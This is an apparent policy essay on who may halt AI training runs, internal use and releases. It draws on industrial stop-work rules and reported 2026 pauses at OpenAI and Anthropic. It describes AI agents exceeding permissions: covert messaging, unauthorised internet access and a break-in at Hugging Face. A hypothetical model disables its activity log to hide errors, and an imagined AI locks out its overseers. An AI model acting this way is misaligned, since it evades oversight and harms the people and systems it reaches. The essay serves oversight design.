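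OpenAI's board also has a four-person Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reported that the committee can halt the release of a new AI system it finds unsafe. Kolter described a milder power, saying the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The difference could matter in a dispute, because someone else would have to agree to a request.

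Outsiders have some influence over this committee through the agreements OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which let the company change its corporate structure in 2025. The committee's role was central to those agreements. OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial ones, and Kolter gained the right to observe meetings of the for-profit company's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already left the committee. But Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. The public therefore can't tell whether it has ever used its main power.

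Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, from 2025, made the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving training and deployment decisions. The company had also pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic now commits to such a delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

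The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may get ahead. A refinery is different, because shutting down a leaking unit doesn't make the refinery next door more dangerous. But whoever wants to halt a run at Anthropic may now have to establish how far behind competitors are, as well as how dangerous the run is. Competitors' progress is hard to judge because they keep their unreleased models secret.

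Google DeepMind relies more on internal committees, which consist of Google's own people. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, committees such as its AGI Safety Council were to approve plans for handling dangerous capabilities.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests before its agents reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation either.

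On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed the faults it knew about, and the tests resumed. The leaders of that response didn't know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. As on Piper Alpha, the people who restarted the work lacked information that colleagues already had. Six days after the incident opened, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

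OpenAI has since made stopping the default for the most serious alerts. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anyone who wants to continue must show that the activity is safe, as the ship's officer required when he refused to lift a box with uncertified gear.

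The rule has two weaknesses. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, so the activity could continue for an hour before anyone has to stop it. The alert also goes to three teams, and each may assume that another will act, as the organisations in Miami did with the cracked bridge. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but it's easier to design a monitor to catch an incident that the designers have already studied.

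### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also paused any research job in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI resumed these jobs one at a time as it judged each one safe. A wider pause followed, which stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks.

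Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the pause. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

OpenAI's two August posts use "we" throughout and don't name the person or committee that ordered the pause. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its Safety and Security Committee had oversight of the company's review of the incident, but overseeing a review is different from approving a restart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also investigated how the agents had behaved. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that OpenAI shared limited data with them and that they called their own review "brief". They examined what had happened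 in July, which left OpenAI to judge whether training was ready to resume. One critic objected in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* that the company had never published the standard its committee applies.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* also linked the pause to reports that agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites.

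OpenAI had better evidence for restarting than the *Deepwater Horizon* crew, who had only a theory about why a warning was harmless. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and some succeeded. The company repaired the weaknesses they found before it resumed training. A test that the company's own systems can fail is far more convincing than such a theory, but OpenAI still designed the test and decided when the repairs were good enough.

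Outsiders had no chance to object before OpenAI restarted training. It resumed on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

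The third halt was to the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Kolter's committee has more power over releases than over anything else, so this could have been its decision. It could equally have been Altman's, or a recommendation from the Advisory Group that nobody opposed, and outsiders cannot tell which from the shelving alone.

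### Anthropic's delays

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. RL environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during training. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Pausing particular environments is a narrow halt, since the rest of training can continue.

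The next delay was larger. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but postponed this until at least January 2027. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. According to Mynavi News, the company wants to protect its model weights better and make its models behave as intended more reliably. Small-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

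Postponing a start is easier than interrupting a run, because nobody has to stop a job that is already going well. The shift directors at Texas City decided against a startup, but their decision never reached the crew. A chief executive who announces a delay publicly avoids that problem, and the announcement is also a modest check because it makes starting early embarrassing.

Anthropic will decide in January whether its improvements are sufficient, and has said it will wait longer if they aren't. It hasn't promised to let anyone else make that decision, although both companies have agreed to admit outside evaluators. Without the original schedule and the criteria for starting, outsiders also can't tell how much of the delay was due to safety.

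Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training on a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research aimed at making later models more capable. During the wait, staff can still use the model for security and safety research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

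A wait like this happens even if nobody notices a danger or has the courage to speak up. But it ends on a set date, whereas the review BP skipped at Texas City required signatures. If the researchers are still worried on the last day, somebody has to decide to extend the wait.

The table sets out the halts. A dash marks a point that the public accounts described here leave open.

| Halt | Trigger | What continued | Who judged the restart |
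|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face break-in and evidence about Astra | Smaller runs, other research, products | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's September pause | Research model gained limited internet access | Work outside its most capable models | OpenAI, after its own break-out tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra release | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | – | – |
| Anthropic's RL environments | – | – | – |
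| Anthropic's pretraining delay | None; the company called it proactive | Small-scale research | Anthropic, in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | End of training for a model that advances the frontier | Security and safety research | Ends after 14 days |

These halts show that management can stop expensive work when it wants to, even though Lotz reports that both companies acknowledge a competitive disadvantage from doing so. They are weak evidence of whether anyone could stop the work against management's wishes, because no public account describes management objecting to any of them.

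### Who may give the order

In its August post on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", but the post does not set out those rules. In a later post, OpenAI committed to slowing or stopping work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", but did not specify who would make that judgment.

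In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction, as Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs*. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says the instruction can come from a researcher or a monitoring system. The Insider adds that the monitor is an AI model and that OpenAI credits it with detecting the September incident. Raj doesn't name a staff role that carries the power. "A researcher" could mean anyone in the research division, which would be close to stop-work authority for research jobs, or only the person who started the job, which would be nearer to a right to refuse.

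OpenAI has not published how often anyone has used the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

The 30-minute rule is the closest thing to a duty to stop in these documents, and it applies to the teams that receive the alert. None of the documents gives an ordinary employee the right to halt a colleague's training run, an internal use of a model or a release. A developer could still grant that right in an internal handbook.

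The main American regulation on refusing dangerous work doesn't fill the gap either, because it applies only when the worker himself is in danger. An engineer who thinks a model might help someone attack a power grid is usually in no more danger than the general public.

### What employees can do instead

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has since January 2026 protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone in the company with the power to investigate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

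Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. Employees can sue over reprisals, which they can't do under the main US workplace safety law. But an engineer who sees a warning in somebody else's test results may not be covered, because his job doesn't include managing risk. He would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and so may not cover a report about a training run that is dangerous but legal.

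The European Union's whistleblower directive covers a wider group, including contractors and former staff, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. Workers can report inside the company or directly to the authorities, and can go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest. An engineer working in San Francisco would probably struggle to use the directive. The Next Web noted that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. If they don't, a worker would have no breach of those rules to report.

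These laws protect a person who reports a danger, but the run continues in the meantime. They suit risks that build up over months, whereas the Hugging Face break-in took days.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, according to press reports listed by The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Their support made the letter safer to sign. It was also easy to give, because the letter asked the government to act.

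On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reported that employees at several developers then urged their executives to pause development. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Altman agreed. The timing suggests the resignation added pressure, but the Hugging Face incident had already worried both companies, and OpenAI had paused training weeks before Coxon left.

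Some employees spoke out without leaving their jobs. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also made their worries public. These researchers have scarce skills and probably have less to fear than a contract welder, who might not be hired again after talking about a client this way. Even so, others preferred to talk in encrypted chats and at private dinners.

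Resigning, like refusing a task, stops only one person's work. Coxon reached far more people than a worker who walks away from a trench, but he gave up his access to the systems he was worried about. If he had stayed and seen a dangerous run, he could have reported it or argued with his managers, but they would still have decided whether to stop it.

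## What would make a halt right credible at an AI developer

A halt right, unlike a resignation, would let a specified person at an AI developer stop a model's training run, internal use or release, and keep it stopped until someone outside that project had looked into the reason. The design below is inferred from industrial practice, not taken from a published proposal, and its time limits and dollar amounts are illustrative.

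### What is different about an AI developer

Pausing a training run does little more than leave chips idle, so a low threshold for stopping is easier to defend there than at a refinery. It is harder to defend for a released service, because people rely on it. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

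A model that behaves well in tests but badly elsewhere does nothing alarming during training, and the harm could come months later. A halt right that required imminent danger would therefore exclude much of what AI evaluators look for.

Most of the people at risk are outside the company, like the drivers under the Miami bridge, so engineers have little reason to stop a run out of fear for their own safety. Rivals may also keep training while one company has stopped, which matters a great deal if the halt lasts six months rather than a weekend.

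### Who may halt, and on what grounds

The US offshore rule gives stop-work authority to everyone, including the steward, because anyone can see sparks near a gas vent. A developer could likewise extend the right to contractors and outside evaluators. But problems in a training run aren't visible to people who happen to be nearby, and the right is little use to someone who can't read the test results and logs. A company that wants more people to use the right has to give more people access to those records.

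California's refinery rule separates refusing a task from shutting down a unit, and a similar split would suit AI developers. Anyone who works on a run or tests it could pause it for 72 hours. A few named halt officers, who don't report to the head of the project, could extend the pause. Only they could restrict a released service, because a mistaken stop there would hurt users as well as the company.

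A developer could list findings that require a halt, much as Chevron did for leaks. The list might include a model reaching the internet without permission, tampering with its monitoring, or passing a capability threshold before its safeguards were ready. For anything else, a doubt that the person raising it can explain in a few sentences should be enough to start the 72-hour pause.

It is harder to write a trigger for a model than for a pipe, whose temperature an engineer can measure. Anthropic's framework contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' November report on Anthropic and thought the company had already crossed that threshold. It's useful that someone outside Anthropic could compare the evidence with the threshold. But people can argue for months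 about what counts as "dramatic", so a trigger also needs a measurement or a named person to settle the argument.

### What stops, how fast, and who hears of it

A halt at a developer could work like an American mine inspector's order, which lets people stay to fix the danger. It would cover the training run, other internal uses of the same model and any agents already working, but let investigators examine an isolated copy. A model can run in several places at once, so ending the training run may not be enough. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

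Claymore's crew chose a gradual shutdown to protect the compressors. A developer can reasonably take a few minutes to save a copy of a model that is only training, but should cut the model off at once if it is acting on someone else's computers. OpenAI's 35-second system seems fast enough for either. The control also has to be out of the model's reach. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imaginary AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Stop controls can also fail for more ordinary reasons. When the *Deepwater Horizon*'s supervisor pressed the disconnect button, the panel lights looked right but the rig did not disconnect.

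A Norwegian safety representative who stops work must report it at once, and an AI developer could automate that report. The system would notify the run's team, the security team, the halt officer on duty, a board member and an outside evaluator. Everyone on a rig hears the same alarm, but a company may not want to describe a security hole to thousands of employees. It could send everyone a one-line notice and give the details to the people who will investigate. Anyone who might restart the work needs those details most, as OpenAI found in July when its responders let the tests resume without knowing about the agents' message board.

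### Who approves the restart

A developer should name one person to approve the restart, as offshore operators do. A second signature matters more at a developer than offshore, because an executive who wrongly restarts a training run does not risk his own life as an offshore manager does. The second signature could come from the person who called the halt or from an outside evaluator, much as both certified members in Ontario must agree to cancel a stop.

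The two would record what had happened, what had changed and which test the correction had passed. The test must be one a bad correction could fail. They could also conclude that there had never been a problem, as the offshore rule allows.

If they disagree, someone outside the company should decide while the run stays stopped, as in Sweden. But few outsiders can interpret a training run. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust" and to the $10 million available to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. A body that settles disputes would need its own experts, and METR couldn't fairly rule on a halt that its own staff had called. The body would also need a deadline, perhaps a week. If it missed the deadline, the run could resume unless it had been halted over a listed trigger.

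### Protecting the person who halts a run

An American miner who claims unfair dismissal can often get his job back while the case continues. An AI developer could promise more by contract. Anyone who called a halt would keep their job until the outside body had ruled, and their shares would continue to vest (become theirs to keep). Shares can make up much of a researcher's pay, and a researcher who loses the job may lose any shares that haven't vested. If she is on an employer-sponsored visa, she may also have only weeks to find another sponsor or leave the country. The company can't decide her immigration status, but it can keep employing her, and her visa usually depends on that job.

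The promise not to retaliate also needs to cover penalties milder than dismissal. A manager can punish a researcher by giving her project's chips to someone else, even if her salary stays the same. For outside evaluators, losing access is the equivalent of dismissal, so their contracts should protect their access.

A federal law could back up these promises, but it would have to be clear to the people relying on it. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for such a law includes whistleblower protection that depends on the term "severe risk". Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the blueprint never defines the term. Without a definition, a researcher deciding whether to speak up couldn't tell if the law covered her.

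Norway and Sweden don't hold safety representatives liable for the cost of a mistaken stop. A developer should copy this rule without changes, since no employee could cover the losses from an idle data centre. It could take the right away from someone who used it in bad faith, as Australia does. But it will often be harder to tell whether an AI halt was a mistake. A crew that stops a lift because a tank may be too heavy can weigh the tank, but if a developer changes the training after a halt and the model then behaves well, it might have done so without the change. Judging people by how many of their halts turned out to be right would therefore be even less fair than it is on a building site.

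People also need to practise halting, as Cullen recommended after Piper Alpha. A developer could halt a real run without warning every few months, time each step and check that the saved copy loads. These drills would use up computing time, but drills on a rig cost money too. The records should include questions like the one at Richmond about whether to stop and think again. They should also list cases where a later review found that somebody should have called a halt, because the number of halts means little without those cases.

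### A Friday-night halt

Suppose a developer is training a model on 20,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, or $50,000 an hour. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, an evaluator on the staff finds that the newest copy of the model switched off its activity log in 6 of 200 test tasks. The copy from a week earlier never did. This could be chance, a fault in the test or a behavior the model is learning. The company sponsors the evaluator's visa, and some of her shares vest in six weeks.

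Under the weak design, company policy allows anyone to stop work "when warranted". She persuades the engineer on duty to stop the run. He has no instructions to save a copy of the model first, so the company loses three hours of training. She posts a message in the team's chat channel, and the head of the run reads it at 8 a.m. Other teams have been using the model all night to write code. The head of the run knows that this test has been unreliable before, so he restarts the run at 10 a.m. without repeating the test. On Monday her manager asks why she didn't wait until somebody senior was awake. By then the system has deleted the logs of the six tasks.

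Under the strong design, she presses a button and types two sentences. The system saves a copy of the model, stops the run, blocks other internal uses and keeps the logs. Notices go out, and half the chips switch to other jobs. On Saturday, she and the halt officer repeat the test 2,000 times on each copy. The new copy switches off its log 58 times, and the old one never does. The head of the run still suspects the test, so he designs another, which gives much the same result.

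They trace the habit to a training environment that the team added on Wednesday night. The environment gave the model higher scores when its errors went unrecorded. They remove it and go back to Wednesday's copy of the model. Other teams can't use the model again until it passes both tests. The halt officer and the evaluator sign the restart at 3 p.m. on Sunday, 42 hours after the halt. If the test had been at fault, they would have resumed from Friday's copy instead.

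The table assumes that, under the weak design, the company discovers the problem four weeks later and has to repeat the training since Wednesday.

| Cost | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Training lost for lack of a saved copy | $150,000 | $0 |
| Idle chips | $650,000 | $1.05 million |
| **Total if the test was at fault** | **$800,000** | **$1.05 million** |
| Training to repeat if the problem was real | $36 million | $2.4 million |
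| **Total if the problem was real** | **$36.8 million** | **$3.45 million** |

The strong design costs $250,000 more if the evaluator was wrong and saves about $33 million if she was right. By the same reasoning as the welder's threshold, it pays for itself if more than about one halt in 130 catches a real problem. The saving would be much smaller if the company noticed the fault within days. But the table leaves out any harm to the public from a model that hides what it does, and the effect on the next evaluator who has to decide whether to call a halt.

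### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI promised to do the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.

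Those powers let an evaluator inspect and report but not order a stop, much like the powers of British offshore safety representatives. Adding the 72-hour pause would let the evaluator pause work over what they found while the company and the outside body argued about it.

METR's work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 shows what this access is like in practice. According to METR's summary, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement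 far more than was ideal.

The blog thezvi called embedded evaluators an excellent commitment but wrote that the companies were not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This limits the evaluators, though one who sees most of the test results can still notice a warning that the company ignored. A bigger weakness is that the evaluators are there at the company's invitation. If an evaluator's organisation halts an expensive run, the company may not invite it back, which is also what a contract welder fears. Fixed terms, and pay from a fund that all the developers contribute to, would reduce that risk.

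### Laws that could stop a model

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticizes lawmakers who want AI kill switches for leaving it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when. Four American proposals from 2026 differ considerably on these points.

Khan describes OpenAI's blueprint from June. A Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains its terms. Tech Trenches, a blog very critical of Anthropic, reports that a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress leaked in October. Amodei made the last proposal in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News lists its five principles.

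| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody; the government tests models before release but can't block them | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 people killed or seriously injured |
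| Amodei's principles | Authorities following a clear procedure | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards that don't match the model's capabilities |

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a company may release its model if the government's testers miss their deadline, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. The leaked draft resembles OSHA's procedure, in which the agency has to ask a court to deal with an imminent danger. The word "imminent" would exclude the evaluator's finding about the activity log. Amodei's principles cover training and internal use as well as release, and would require risk assessments when training or internal use begins. The review BP skipped at Texas City would have done the most good at the equivalent stage. But because these are only principles, an agency would still need a definition of unacceptable risk.

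The Kill Switch Act suits released services better than training. Companies would have to be able to limit access, disable single capabilities or return to an earlier version. An order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would preserve the model's weights and records. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, compared with $1.2 million a day for idle chips in the example above, so paying the fine to stay on schedule would make little financial sense.

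The Act could complement an internal halt right but couldn't replace it. It would cover only companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, which seems to exclude models still in training. Anadolu notes that the emergency powers generally apply to behaviour outside controlled testing, so even the Hugging Face break-in might not have triggered them. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, but the one involving OpenAI's agents was over in less time than that.

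Amodei also wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve its successors. An agency could extend this wait, whereas only Anthropic can extend the 14-day version it is trying out. Researchers could spend the time running tests like the evaluator's. But a developer could avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable". Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides what counts as forbidden capability research and what counts as permitted safety research. Under a law, an evaluator would need a log of every job that used the new model to check whether the company had kept to that distinction.

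### What staff could bargain for

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Pamela Mishkin, who announced it, encouraged people who stay in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". These employees have some leverage because a company that loses a dozen senior researchers can't quickly replace them.

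It is difficult to hold a company to commitments it can change, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Staff would be in a stronger position if their employment contracts included the halt right. The United Steelworkers at Norco and the American coal miners negotiated their powers with employers, and AI staff could ask for elected safety representatives on similar terms. The miners' experience suggests that representatives need years of training to use such powers well, but AI companies reorganise their safety teams long before that much time has passed.

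A coalition across several companies could compare what each one offers. The Irish Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to slow down. A contract clause that lets one employee pause one run is a smaller step, which each company could take without talking to the others.

### Pauses that outsiders can't check

The blog Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that its pretraining delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by "more than a month". The blog believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic still controls the dates and the standard.

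He is right about this delay, but a developer could make the next one easier to check. Before a run, it could give an outside evaluator the planned start date, the size of the run and the conditions for starting. The evaluator could then look at the job records and say publicly whether the chips had been training the model. That answer would reveal far fewer secrets than METR's report did, so the company would have less excuse to redact it. The evaluator would need to see all the computers the company owns or rents, since the company could otherwise move the run to ones the evaluator can't see. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends that the government speed up work on technology that would let parties who distrust each other verify an agreement.

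### Misuse by employees and by governments

An employee with a grudge, or an intruder using her account, could halt a run maliciously. In the example, a full 72-hour pause would cost up to $3.6 million. Sweden's figures suggest that people seldom abuse this kind of power, but a single halt there rarely costs so much. A developer could require a second person's agreement if the same employee wants to pause the same run again without new evidence. The first pause could still cost the full amount, and the company would have to accept that risk to keep the right independent of management.

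Governments can do more damage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says the Commerce Department's order in June cited "undefined national security concerns". Nolan reports that Anthropic's models were off for several weeks. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), objects more broadly that the regulator is the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. He says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch.

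But the June order shows that the American government can already shut down a model. The legal writer Alan Rozenshtein argues, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal, that there is no legal framework for when it should use that power and by what standard. A good statute would list the grounds for an order, limit how long it lasts and let a court hear new evidence, as in Chevron's appeal in Britain. It should also prevent officials from using export controls to get around those limits, or companies would face the new power on top of the old one.

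In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said a federal kill switch was very unlikely to stop a cyberattack in time. He also expected it to create a "false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires. His point about speed is convincing, and it favours letting people inside the company order the first stop. His second worry applies to any minimum standard. Offshore operators can set a lower threshold for stopping work than the federal rule does, and an AI law could let developers do the same.

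### Losing ground to competitors

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimated that they lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months in most cases.

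The evaluator's halt lasted 42 hours. A company would need more than twenty halts of that length to lose the six weeks Anthropic chose to give up, and it would learn something about its training from them. Fear of competitors is therefore a weak reason to refuse evaluators the right to call a short halt. The decision to halt also shouldn't depend on competitors' progress, since an evaluator can judge whether a log is missing but doesn't know how far along Google is.

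Long pauses are different because a company may well be unable to sustain one alone. Experts discussing the AI workers' July letter told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down by itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A legally required wait for every American developer would answer both concerns better than promises between rivals. It would not bind Chinese companies, so the concern about slowing down alone would partly remain for any pause long enough to use up the American lead.
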